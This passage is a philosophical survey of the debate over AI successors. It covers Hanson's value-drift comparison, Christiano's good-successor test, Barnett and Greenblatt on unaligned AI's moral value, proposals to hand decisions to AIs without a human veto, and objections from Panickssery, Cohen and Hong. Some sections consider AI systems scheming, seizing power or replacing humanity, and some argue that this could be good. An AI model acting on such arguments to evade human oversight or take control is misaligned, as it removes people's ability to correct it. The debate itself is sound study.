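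Empathy may be one of these biases. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that people imagine what others feel partly by reusing the brain machinery behind their own feelings. This shortcut could evolve because human brains share a design. Gradient descent, which trains an AI system by repeatedly making small adjustments to reduce its errors, doesn't start with a humanlike brain to reuse, so the system might learn to predict pain accurately without minding it.

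Hanson can reply that AI systems will need human-like values to do human jobs. An AI nurse has to notice distress and respond kindly, and an AI manager has to keep promises. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks it is too quick to infer that AI systems will have values like ours because developers will train them to fit into the human economy. A system could do the nurse's job well for reasons other than caring about patients. Hanson also expects laws and social pressure to restrain AI systems as they restrain people, but Carlsmith doubts that this would continue once AI systems held most of the hard power.

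Hanson's other reply is that biology's limits are temporary, since people will eventually be able to alter their genes and brains. This is true of the distant future, but with this reply Hanson concedes that unmodified humans might stay within limits for a long time. A commenter on *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* explains that Hanson expects AI systems to start out somewhat human-like and to keep many human traits even after they become very strange.

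The disagreement is about both how far AI systems' values start from ours and how far the values of any successors can drift. If drift has no limit, the starting distance may hardly matter eventually, and Hanson's comparison looks fair. But if biology keeps human values within a certain range, while AI systems start outside it or can leave it, the difference could last as long as that biology does.

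Garfinkel also doubts that random drift has been the main cause of long-run change. The average human society of AD 1000 was very different from that of 10,000 BC, but his intuition is that the difference would have been less than half as large without technological and economic change. He argues that people's values changed to a significant degree because their way of life had changed, and that they didn't take up farming out of a new liking for hierarchy or disease.

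One commenter offers vegetarianism as a counterexample. For centuries it has been much more common in India than in southern China, though the two have fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel accepts that such quasi-random cultural differences can matter greatly and last a long time, but still thinks technology explains more over long enough periods.

His account partly supports Hanson's view and partly weakens it. If values mostly follow the way people make a living, human values might settle once technology stops changing, and the lack of a visible limit on past changes is weaker evidence about the future. But AI would itself be an enormous technological change, and it could shift human values a long way even if every AI system remained obedient. Garfinkel adds that random drift might matter relatively more if competition between societies weakened.

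### Gradual and sudden change

Many people feel that Hanson is comparing unlike things, since grandchildren who care less about honour than we do seem very different from AI systems that kill everyone within a decade. A commenter on *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* caricatures his position as the view that we should be fairly relaxed about being murdered soon because we can't preserve our values anyway. This is unfair, because Hanson does not expect AI systems to be more murderous than people. But it does point to an omission in his argument, which is that killing people harms them whatever their killers go on to value.

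Even without violence, gradual change might be better because people partly endorse it. Parents argue with their children, give way on some points and sometimes decide that the children were right. To them, this feels more like changing their minds than losing their values. But approving of each step doesn't mean approving of the eventual result. A woman may approve of nearly everything her daughter believes, and the daughter may feel the same about her own child, yet the woman might be horrified by what her descendants believe ten generations later.

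Slow change also gives people time to notice mistakes and reverse them. Hanson's best reply is that change among humans may not stay slow. He thinks values already change much faster than they used to, and he expects this to continue and intensify even without AI. Barnett similarly says that value drift covers much more than ordinary cultural change, and that a future without misaligned AI could still bring upheavals as dramatic as an invasion by hostile aliens. These replies show that a human-run future could also change dangerously fast, but someone who cares about correcting mistakes should still prefer whichever path leaves more time to do it.

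### Whether normal drift is acceptable drift

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, coined the term "value deathism" in 2010 for the tendency to accept value drift because it seems inevitable. He compares it to the way people who believe death is almost impossible to avoid may persuade themselves that it isn't real or that it is good. But whether something can be prevented is a separate question from whether it is bad. Nesov argues that when future agents' values change, the future will be much worse by our values than it could have been, whether the change is sudden or gradual, though gradual change is easier to excuse as normal.

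A critic replied that such a future is bad from the original viewpoint, better from the new one and ideal from neither. Nesov's defenders can accept this, because by "our values" they mean a standard that stays the same even if everyone who holds it disappears. They need not want everyone to think alike forever, because a future that is excellent by that standard could include many people whose preferences keep changing.

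Hanson can concede that drift is harmful and still argue that it does similar harm whether the successors are humans or machines, so anyone who would control AI systems to prevent it should be equally willing to control future humans. He can add that the control might be worse than the drift. Nesov's argument shows that drift is not fine merely because it is normal, but it does not affect Hanson's comparison between humans and AI.

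Carlsmith draws a conclusion from the comparison that Hanson dislikes. If human descendants, without intervention, will create a world that we would find worthless even after full reflection, then anyone who wants the future to be valuable has a reason to exert more control over human values. Carlsmith points out that this need not involve brainwashing anyone or freezing today's opinions. For example, diverting a rolling boulder from a button that would create one person to a button that would create someone with better values does not brainwash the first person.

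Hanson suggests we should be glad that the ancient Greeks did not make later people more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because even beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad that nobody had given them different values. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad, after reflection, that they hadn't. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have persuaded him that it was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by the values he would have held after reflection.

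Hanson cannot easily use that answer, because he denies that reasoning explains much of how values change. If Aristotle would have accepted the abolition of slavery on reflection, then history contains more learning and less loss than Hanson suggests. If Aristotle would have remained horrified, the loss by his standard was real, and it is unclear why we should be happy to suffer the same loss. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be, but he shares Hanson's discomfort with controlling the values of future people and thinks efforts to align AI should prompt it too. He notes that training raises more serious worries about brainwashing than the boulder does, because training does not look like creating a mind from scratch.

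### Whether people fear AI because it is alien

Hanson suspects that many people fear AI because they "other" it, treating it as a suspicious outsider because it is different. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, these people believe that AI systems are more likely than future humans to murder, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, so he concludes that only an arbitrary preference for their own group explains why these people fear AI more than future humans.

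This diagnosis alone cannot support Hanson's view, since it assumes that those beliefs are false. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and similar thinkers are generally happy to care about conscious AI systems even though they run on silicon. Some differences also justify fear. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you can reasonably worry about him gaining power. When we condemn racism or cruelty to animals, we usually say that someone has overlooked a similarity that matters, such as a shared ability to suffer. Hanson would have to show that AI systems resemble us in the ways that make people safe to live with.

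One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks Hanson has a better point about groups. The smartest people in the world could perhaps defeat everyone else, but they don't try, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. AI systems might not form a side either. A system trying to seize power would have to tell others about its plan, and any of them might expose it. A system trained to catch deception would have no obvious reason to protect a deceiver just because both were AI systems. Another commenter objects that this assumes many of the systems are robustly aligned. If they aren't, they might fight one another instead of uniting, which could be just as bad for humans.

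## The view that successors with other values still produce much of worth

Hanson and his critics disagree about how far successors' values will move from ours. By an impartial standard, how far values move matters less than what they become. If monks build a monastery for perpetual prayer and their successors turn it into a hospital, the successors completely ignore the founders' wishes, yet patients recover there. An AI civilisation that disregarded everything people asked of it could contain nobody at all, or it could contain vast numbers of beings whose lives go well.

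### Good successors and aligned ones

In a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI is morally valuable, Christiano gives two reasons why it could be good for AI systems to spread through the universe and achieve their goals. The systems might be aligned, so that their success is also ours, or they might have goals of their own that we would be glad to see them achieve. He spends most of his time on alignment but considers the second possibility a plausible backup plan. If forced to guess, he would say it recovers a quarter of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, but he says more thought could move that figure to zero or above 90%.

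He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the future with aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90. This test is demanding, because a successor whose future was worth 60 would fail it even though most of the value would survive. A competent aligned AI passes easily, because people who hand it control can still change their minds.

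Christiano distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern, because things can go well or badly for it, from whether it wants things that would be good to bring about. People tend to confuse the two. If a conscious system suffered when frustrated and wanted to cover every planet with a company logo, it would be wrong to torment it, but it would still be foolish to give it the galaxy. Greaves's unconscious AI that creates large numbers of thriving beings is the reverse case. Christiano thinks that what the AI wants matters most for the long-run future.

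He worries that compassionate people who argue for the welfare of AI systems will slip into arguing that we should welcome whatever those systems choose to do. Developers may soon be able to build systems optimized to seem sympathetic, and anyone who hesitated to hand over the universe to them would look like a moral monster. He accepts that people can also make the opposite mistake and treat creatures that deserve their sympathy terribly.

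### Children and corporations

Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. They agree that a universe of paperclips would be bad but don't believe a real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano suspects that they are thinking of AIs as children. He finds it just as realistic to compare AIs to corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing some strange analogue of profit. That might be valuable in itself, but it certainly isn't obvious. A commenter on Christiano's essay points out that a worthless expansion could even be worse than human extinction if other civilisations would otherwise have settled the same galaxies.

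Christiano says that neither comparison is remotely accurate. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary its human author wrote with help from language models, gives some reasons. Parents can roughly predict how children will develop because people have long experience of raising them, and nobody can copy a child a million times. Corporations are bound by laws that states enforce, and they have no experiences of their own, whereas AI systems might. An automated PepsiCo would be more worrying than the real one because it wouldn't be bound by such laws. If its components had experiences, whether that made it better would depend on what they felt. The comparison with corporations is most useful as a reminder that people already build powerful things whose goals they wouldn't want to shape the whole universe.

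### Reciprocity between civilisations

Christiano also thinks that some unaligned AIs could be good successors. His argument starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people who can't repay him because he would have wanted their help if their positions were reversed, and he has similar intuitions about aliens. If alignment is very hard, humanity's relationship with an unaligned AI resembles its relationship with aliens. Humans hold the power because they got here first, but using it to keep the AI from existing might mean a serious risk of extinction, or of building a different AI that nobody would be happy with, so a good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over control.

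He develops this into a thought experiment that he calls completely insane. A civilisation simulates a planet like Earth and restarts the simulation until evolution produces intelligent life. When the simulated people are slightly less advanced than their simulators, the simulators show them the real world and give them control of it. The simulated people would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than biological people, so they could soon overtake their simulators. They would be safe from ecological disaster, and they would find alignment easier because the AI they built wouldn't think much faster than they did.

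If every civilisation handed control of its world to people it had simulated, each would lose its own world but receive another from whoever had simulated it. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than accepting a 10% chance of extinction. But if only some took part, the ruthless civilisations would keep their own worlds and also gain those of the generous ones. He therefore proposes testing the simulated people and handing over control only to those who would do the same for others. If one civilisation in ten qualified, the search would take about ten times as many resources, but the rest of the argument would not change.

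There is also a selfish argument for creating the aliens. We can't be sure whether we are the simulators or the people being tested. If we are the simulators, we give up a lot by creating the aliens, but if we are being tested, our willingness to create them gets us out of the simulation. Christiano thinks this should appeal even to people who choose actions only for their causal effects. Updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy one would have chosen before learning which position one occupies, supports the shuffle more directly.

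Commenters thought the test was harder than Christiano did. A civilisation that gives control to just anyone is no better than a random one, so the simulators must find people who would check their own successors, who would check theirs, and so on. A perfect simulation has to use less computing power than its simulators have, so exact checking could only pass control to ever smaller civilisations. The simulators would therefore have to predict how aliens would behave in circumstances they could not fully reproduce, which one commenter thought might be as difficult as alignment. Christiano answered that anyone able to rerun evolution could test extensively under different conditions, and could recruit some of the aliens to help explain the rest.

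Another commenter pointed out that handing over control might do good here, if the successor uses this part of the universe well, or elsewhere, if the policy of handing over leads other civilisations to give control to beings like us. Christiano leans slightly toward caring more about the good done elsewhere, which a measure of the value kept here would not include.

The reciprocity argument is strongest for successors that arose as we did. Christiano doubts that it would matter if the simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones. But a system that developers train on human text and then adjust for commercial work differs from us far more than that, and nothing in the argument shows that it would hand control to others if it were in our position. The argument gives some reason to think that good unaligned successors are possible, but little reason to expect companies to build one.

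### Whether a good successor is just an aligned one

Some readers objected that such a successor would be good only because it happened to share our values. One argued that if we would rather give the universe to the simulated people than take a 10% risk of extinction, it must be because we expect them to be more or less friendly, which would mean they are aligned by luck.

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. As Christiano uses the word, an assistant who buys you apples because he thinks you like them is aligned with you, even if you prefer oranges. A stranger who grows oranges for her own reasons isn't aligned with you, though you may end up happier with what she grows.

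The rest of the objection is partly right, because a successor whose aims had nothing in common with our standard could meet it only by accident. But the successor need not want the same things we do. People can be glad that a friend loves fishing even if fishing bores them. The overlap has to be at a more general level, such as caring that someone is enjoying life. One commenter suggests asking whether we could imagine wanting what the successor wants if only inessential facts about us were different, though he doesn't claim to know which facts are essential. Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because his examples of ruined futures lack consciousness or variety, which most people would consider essential.

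Christiano concludes that we should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if we know how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. People with aligned AI could think for longer and still hand over control later, while a handover may be impossible to reverse. This advantage depends on people using the extra time well, and Barnett is much less confident that they would.

### Consciousness in AI systems

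In a 2024 essay on the moral value of unaligned AIs, Barnett judges the future by total utilitarianism, the view that the best future contains the greatest total of wellbeing or satisfied preferences. By this standard, a goal is not worse just because it is strange. To Barnett, a person's desire for a luxury watch seems no worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but fulfilling either might give someone satisfaction. Alignment would then matter if unaligned systems were less likely to be conscious, to want more conscious beings, or to aim at the general good.

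Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses, which many people think are conscious, last shared an ancestor with humans more than 530 million years ago. That ancestor was a primitive worm, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. He adds that most theories of consciousness are based on kinds of information processing that machines could share with animals. Aligned and unaligned systems would also be trained similarly on human data, so there is no clear reason to expect only the aligned ones to be conscious.

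The last point is his strongest, because it requires only a comparison between the two kinds of system. But it supports his view only if AI systems can be conscious. If none can, a human-run future would still contain humans and any other conscious beings they chose to create, while a future run by AI systems that had replaced humanity might contain no conscious beings.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the same brain has to both learn and think, and that pleasure and pain may have evolved to make this possible. Gradient descent adjusts an AI system from outside, and the system never receives the reward as an input it could experience. Shah agrees that AI systems might feel pleasure and pain, but he is less confident of this than Barnett is.

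### Lives created on purpose

Barnett accepts that people who share human values might create more happy beings because they want such beings to exist, but he thinks this consideration is weak. Few people are total utilitarians, and people are having fewer children. Humans seem to create other conscious creatures most often to use them, for instance as food. Most people also want to preserve wild places, while an AI without that attachment might build data centres there and run immense numbers of conscious minds.

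Barnett expects people with obedient AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AI systems working for them were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper, and the same would be largely true if unaligned systems were in charge. He therefore finds considerations on both sides and concludes that, for a total utilitarian, alignment might be roughly neutral. He still supports alignment work because it would benefit people alive now.

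Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, thinks this leaves out nearly everything that matters. He expects that the vast majority of beings who matter morally will exist because someone wanted them to live good lives, and that only a tiny fraction of computing power will go to economic production. Minds designed to have wonderful lives could also contain far more value per unit of computing power than minds designed to run factories. Christiano had made a similar point under his own essay, saying that if an AI wants many objects of some kind and they happen to be conscious, they will probably contain little worthwhile experience, because nobody is optimizing for it.

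In an invented example, ordinary activity produces one unit of wellbeing per unit of resources whether humans or AIs are in charge, and humans spend 1% of their resources on creating good lives for their own sake. The table gives the value of the AI-run future as a percentage of the human-run future's value.

| Wellbeing per unit spent on creating good lives | AI spends 0% on this | AI spends 0.1% | AI spends 2% |
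|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 93% | 108% |
| 100 | 50% | 55% | 150% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 11% | 199% |

In the top row, the successor's aims make little difference, and Barnett is about right that the outcome is nearly neutral. In the bottom row, an AI that never tries to create good lives loses 99% of the value, even though humans rarely tried either. But an AI that tried twice as hard as humans would double the value. Greenblatt's point therefore means that more value depends on the successor's aims, but it doesn't show whether humans or AI would do better. He grants that his considerations don't amount to a clear case against unaligned AI.

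Barnett replied that selfishness can produce as much value as altruism, because an extremely good experience should count as much when an AI gives it to itself as when it gives it to someone else. Greenblatt agreed that it would count but expects selfish agents to create far fewer beings, since they gain nothing from most of the beings who could exist. For example, ten billion people who pampered themselves would use the universe's resources very inefficiently. Barnett thinks AI systems might care more about reproducing than humans do, while Shah finds the opposite more plausible, given that most humans have at least one child.

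The by-products could also be bad. One reader of Barnett's essay expects AI systems to spend more time producing than consuming, and suspects that fear and stress could be useful to intelligent workers even if pain is not. A commenter on Christiano's essay thinks evolution may have arrived at pain because it is the simplest way to guide behaviour. An AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain for the same reason, and their consciousness would then make the future worse. Barnett's argument depends on AI systems being conscious and having experiences that are good on the whole.

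### Who would aim at the general good

Greenblatt's argument doesn't require most people to be altruists. Suppose those who want to do as much impartial good as possible hold 10% of the world's resources, and everyone else competes for status by buying land on Earth or the best-looking stars. The altruists could then buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply, because few others would want it. He also notes that the richest people already give large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism, and he guesses that this will increase.

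Greenblatt also expects thoughtful humans to converge on views fairly close to his own. The essay *On The Convergence of Human Ethics At Reflective Equilibrium* gives a reason for doubt. Its writer has almost no competitive instinct, can't bring themselves to care which team wins a match, and suggests that a person with much stronger instincts for dominance might remain a Nazi even after reflection. If that is right, Greenblatt has to rely on the altruists being rich enough and on people with cruel aims not outbidding them.

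Shah offers a simple model of why human control might still be better. In it, there are a million possible sets of values, all consistent with the moral concepts that humans and AI systems share. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, and gives each equal weight, so an aligned AI gives yours a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some number S of the million, drawn at random. The chance that yours is among them is S in a million, and if so, yours gets a weight of 1/S. The expected weight of your values is therefore one in a million whatever S is, a thousandth of their weight under human control.

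Barnett objects that concern for conscious experience is a simple idea that many kinds of intelligent being might arrive at, rather than one value picked at random from a million. He thinks this is especially likely if they are conscious themselves and learned their concepts from human writing. To him, humans being only slightly utilitarian suggests that they are not unusual in this respect. Shah answers that pleasure, pain and empathy are important parts of why any humans are utilitarians, and that AI systems may not have them.

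Barnett pointed out that explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, more common among autistic people, whom he describes as having less of the empathy that involves sharing others' emotions. Shah is right to give this little weight, because nearly all humans have some of that empathy, so differences among them are weak evidence about minds that may have none.

Barnett and Shah also mean somewhat different things by "unaligned AI". Barnett expects that developers, even if they don't fully solve alignment, will select for systems that behave kindly. That sounds to Shah like a world where alignment has largely succeeded, and he would be more optimistic about it too. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, partly supports Barnett by describing current models as much nicer, more patient, more honest and more selfless than humans. But Davidson warns that training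 for economic output could change this, and that an AI takeover would itself suggest that alignment had failed and the AI might have alien values.

A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* explains why this warning matters. The commenter expects an AI's values to be better than the average person's but is far less certain about them, so learning that an AI had seized power should lower the estimate of its values more than learning the same about a human would. Barnett's argument is therefore more convincing for imperfectly aligned systems that people gradually come to rely on than for systems that seize control.

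## Better values or human continuity as the standard

Barnett and his critics argue about how much good an AI civilisation would contain. People who agree on that could still disagree about whether to welcome one. Those who think present values are probably mistaken may hope for successors with better values, while others may think the end of humanity would be a loss however well its replacements lived.

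### Why successors might do better by disagreeing

The case for welcoming changed values starts from moral progress. Earlier societies kept slaves, tortured criminals and exploited foreigners, and most of their members saw little wrong with it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, published by Forethought, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) says it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society without massive moral errors.

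His main example of a possible present error is the suffering of wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings. Most people have never thought about this suffering, let alone judged it unimportant. He fears that people will be just as slow to notice the suffering of digital minds, which could vastly outnumber humans. If present values contain mistakes like these, successors who copied them perfectly could still waste most of the future's potential value, even though nothing would be lost as judged by our present values.

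Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions, provided they reflect on moral questions and change their priorities in response to good arguments. They would pursue what is objectively good, if anything is. If nothing is, they would act like a parliament in which each moral theory holds seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after reflection. He guesses that a future without this guidance would be worth only a small fraction of the best possible future.

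One alternative is to keep humans in charge and let AI systems advise them. He expects people to ignore the most important advice, because the moral errors that survive tend to be the ones people least want to correct. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. He compares a human veto over AI decisions to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

Before any handover, he would want strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming, such as consistently good conduct when they had the chance to misbehave, or research that reveals their motives. He thinks they should be good at moral philosophy and want to keep revising their values instead of locking them in. Their preferences should be coherent and change only for good reasons, which he says is not yet true of AI systems. They should be vastly more intelligent than people before they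 make most decisions, and they should first succeed at less important work, such as running a company. If the handover came early, he would want a legal process for people to take back control.

These conditions mostly concern the systems' starting values and how they reason, not the values they will eventually reach. A system can pass every test and then reason its way to conclusions its creators would have rejected. Bentham's Bulldog regards this as the purpose of the handover, since a system can correct its creators only if it can surprise them. But it also means that people can't learn from testing what kind of future they are choosing. Running a company well is little evidence of good judgement about which minds should exist.

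### How anyone could recognise better values

A weak chess player can identify a stronger one because the stronger one wins, but ethics has no such test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. Once people have enough assurance that they are, they can ask the systems whether objective moral truths exist and what they are. But philosophers judge a moral argument partly by whether its conclusion seems right to them, so they might find a system with better values monstrous and be impressed by one that told them what they wanted to hear.

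The same problem affects the argument from moral progress, because we judge changes such as the abolition of slavery by values that those changes helped to form. Still, people can recognise some improvements without sharing the new values. A slaveholder who believed that enslaved parents hardly grieved for their children was wrong about a fact. If he thought it would be wicked for anyone to sell his children while accepting the sale of theirs, he was also applying his principle inconsistently. A critic could point out both mistakes without converting him to modern morality. People could similarly check an AI system's claim to have found a false belief or a contradiction in their views.

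This kind of checking works less well if the successor's basic aims are different. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if you would refuse a drink after learning that it was poisoned, you have a reason to refuse it now. The example is convincing because you already want to live. If reflection led you to want something unrelated to anything you care about now, you might have learned something or you might only have changed. He answers that a true moral claim by definition describes something you should care about. But that definition doesn't help people distinguish a successor that has found moral truths from one that only thinks it has.

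Agreement between different AI systems might help a little. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before acting, mainly to stop any one company from seizing power. Agreement would be stronger evidence of truth if the systems had learned independently, but systems trained on much the same human writing may share its mistakes.

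### Whether values will change anyway

Some people fear that even careful reflection would lead AI systems to values that seem alien to us. Bentham's Bulldog replies that values could stay roughly the same for millions of years only if someone locked them in, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced their values on every later society. Otherwise values will drift, and he expects those that spread most efficiently to become dominant unless there is a strong effort to guide the change. He therefore thinks alien values are a drawback of almost any acceptable future, not a special objection to handing decisions to AI systems.

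This reply works best against someone who wants present values to last forever. But even if values drift in every future, humans may survive in only some of them. A woman may accept that her great-grandchildren will reject her religion and still object to having none.

### A preference for one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery objects to the idea that people should be happy for better AI systems to replace them. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilized so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

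In the comments on her post, Panickssery says she has no reason to think that her wish to have descendants is related to "the right thing to do". A successor could therefore do everything right and still leave that wish unfulfilled. Bentham's Bulldog thinks few people believe in objective moral truths without wanting to follow them, but someone can share her preference whether or not they believe in such truths.

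Panickssery says that biology hardwired her preference for humans. One commenter replies that biology also gave him a desire to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Another thinks the comparison is misleading, since people can keep some evolved preferences without sacrificing their other goals. But preferring humans can also involve a sacrifice, because a world reserved for them might exclude other minds capable of joy.

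*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the opposite view, which favors AI replacing humanity, could spread because it relieves the distress of thinking about the dangers of AI. This might explain the view's appeal, but a comforting belief can still be true, just as an evolved preference can be worth keeping.

The preference for humanity differs from a preference for one's own family because nearly everyone alive can share it, and the minds that would gain from a replacement don't exist yet. Bentham's Bulldog argues that digital minds will probably be so numerous that keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. But this argument supports a handover only once digital minds exist, or if people are going to create them anyway. Someone who wants humanity to continue could avoid the conflict by not creating them.

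In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander (2024) objects to replacement for a different reason. He would be more willing to accept AI successors that were conscious, existed as separate individuals and cared about art and philosophy, but he doubts that such systems would appear by default. Music, for example, may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, so AIs might not care about it.

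Even if the successors had all of these qualities, Alexander would still feel some resistance. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced and presumably have hopes and dreams, but he would still want humanity to defeat them. He bets that even Larry Page would agree, although the Google cofounder reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander explains this reaction by appealing to rights to life, liberty and property, so he would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not replace humans by force.

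A standard based on rights rules out conquest but does not require humanity to continue. In Alexander's optimistic story, AI systems and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to human partners. If nobody forces this outcome on them, it violates none of the rights he lists, but Panickssery would still regard humanity's disappearance as a loss.

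### Cherishing what already exists

The philosophers G. A. Cohen and Samuel Scheffler defend attachment to existing things in more general terms. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) argues for a bias toward keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. Suppose a museum could either add a statue worth 5 or destroy a statue worth 5 to make one worth 10. Both choices add 5 to the total value, so someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent, while Cohen would keep the old statue.

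Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, explains Cohen's reasoning that anyone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats it as a mere container of beauty, when they should also care about the statue itself. Cohen also defends the bias toward existing valuable things on the grounds that a thing can matter because of its special relation to someone, and that people must accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

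Scheffler bases the bias on what it means to value something. In Nebel's summary, valuing requires attachment, and people can become attached only to things they are acquainted with. You can't value a friend you haven't met the way you value the friends you have. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that existing attachments give us some of our strongest reasons to want human generations to continue and flourish. His conservatism therefore concerns the future as well as the past, since people who love music usually want there to be musicians after they die. Greaves, reviewing the book, objects that parts of the account describe what people already care about without giving them a further reason to care.

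Nebel finds problems with both defences. If every existing thing of value deserves protection, we should have some reason to preserve a pleasant sensation rather than replace it with a better one, which seems wrong. If protection depends on our attachments, it leaves out things nobody has become attached to, such as a wilderness on a distant planet.

Attachments also change, so they may not provide a lasting standard. Under Scheffler's argument, people who love humanity have a reason to preserve it. But children who grow up with AI companions may become attached to them too, and their descendants might care more about AI companions than about other humans. Under the same argument, those descendants would have a reason to protect the AI systems.

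Nebel proposes that we should preserve things worth caring about for their own sake when continuing to exist is good for them. If someone kills a man and creates a happier man, the second man's happiness does not make up for what the first man lost. The second man would not have been deprived of anything if he had never existed. This gives people a strong reason not to let AI systems kill them.

It is less clear whether Nebel's principle also counts against a peaceful extinction in which each generation chooses to have fewer children. Nobody dies early, and the children who are never born are not deprived of anything. The principle would count against this extinction only if humanity itself can fare well or badly, as Nebel thinks an ecosystem or a friendship can.

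### Whether slow change is also a loss

Panickssery accepts extremely gradual change, as long as each generation comes from the one before it and endorses the change, and nobody replaces the whole population at any particular moment. She compares this to the evolution of humans from chimps. In her contrasting example, chimps raise llamas for meat, but the llamas become intelligent, sterilize the chimps, and take over the planet. She objects to this even though the llamas have become morally good and use no violence.

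She might even accept a very fast version of evolution, in which someone copied her family into a computer, simulated their descendants' lives, and let the eventual descendants repopulate the world. But the simulation would have to include every life in full, because she values her children for themselves, not only for the grandchildren they might produce. She is less certain about editing her own genes one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, but thinks she might agree if she could reflect on each step.

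So her view does not condemn slow change among human descendants, even if they lose their values along the way. Suppose humans edit themselves over a million years until they are exactly like the AI systems that engineers elsewhere built in a decade to replace their own species. The two civilisations now have the same values and way of life. Panickssery could welcome the first and regret the second, because people in the first lived through and endorsed every step. Comparing the final civilisations would not reveal the loss she cares about, so applying her standard requires judging their whole histories.

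Someone else might want successors to keep particular human traits, such as biological bodies, families or the ability to grieve. By that standard, both civilisations would be equally bad if they had lost those traits, and slow change could destroy as much value as sudden replacement. Other humans could also threaten those traits. One commenter on Panickssery's post suggests that most people might decide, after reflection, that having a child without genetic or other enhancements is a form of child abuse.

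### A gain and a total loss

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, supposes that the resources needed for one happy human could instead support ten AI minds, each with 100 times as much wellbeing. Replacing one human with ten of these minds would multiply total wellbeing by 1,000, so someone who cares only about the total should keep replacing humans until none remain.

Hong finds that most theories that judge outcomes only by wellbeing favour this replacement. The replacement also raises average wellbeing, and it is still favoured if we give extra weight to people who are worse off. For example, if we add up the square roots of everyone's wellbeing, so that further gains to someone already happy count for less, each replacement still multiplies the value by 100. The main exception is a strict view on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for some particular person. On this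 view, the replacement is neither better nor worse.

The table applies Hong's figures to an invented future with enough resources for 1,000 billion humans, each with a wellbeing of 1. The last column counts only human lives.

| Future | Humans (billions) | AI minds (billions) | Total wellbeing (billions) | Result by total wellbeing | Result if only human lives count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | baseline | baseline |
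| AI minds replace humans | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times as good | 100% loss |
| Humans keep 1% of resources | 10 | 9,900 | 990,010 | 990 times as good | 99% loss |

The second row is an enormous gain if the goal is the greatest total wellbeing, but a complete loss if only human lives count. If AI systems have no wellbeing, a possibility Hong sets aside, the same row is a total loss on both standards.

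Cohen's bias does not by itself lead to the 100% loss because, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes in its review of his essays, the bias is not absolute. Someone who counts each unit of human wellbeing as worth 50 units of AI wellbeing would still find the replacement 20 times as good as the human future. They would have to give human wellbeing more than 1,000 times as much weight to prefer the human future. An attachment can be strong enough to make someone keep a statue rather than replace it with a slightly better one without being that strong. Only someone who refuses to trade humanity for any amount of other goods will call the replacement a total loss whatever it achieves.

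Hong tries to oppose complete replacement without such a refusal. He counts the wellbeing of groups as well as individuals and gives priority to groups that are worse off. One might similarly object to destroying the last polar bears to build a shopping mall, even if the mall's total benefit to people exceeded the bears' wellbeing. His theory reserves some resources for humanity, though not necessarily most of them.

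*Suicidal Compassion*, an AI Frontiers essay, treats the disagreement as a practical danger. It claims that many people involved in AI development are utilitarians or lean strongly that way, and that their impartiality between species could lead them to favour replacing humans with AI systems.

### Dividing the universe

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which people keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while reflective AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe. He argues that most people care mainly about Earth and its surroundings, and that distant resources would take a very long time to reach.

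One of Panickssery's commenters proposes a similar division. People with ordinary values would control everything within a billion light years, and people who want to maximize impartial value would control everything beyond that. Another commenter estimates that humanity could reach only about 10 billion light years. If that is right and matter is evenly distributed, the nearer region would contain about a thousandth of the reachable matter. Those who want to maximize value could then have nearly everything they wanted.

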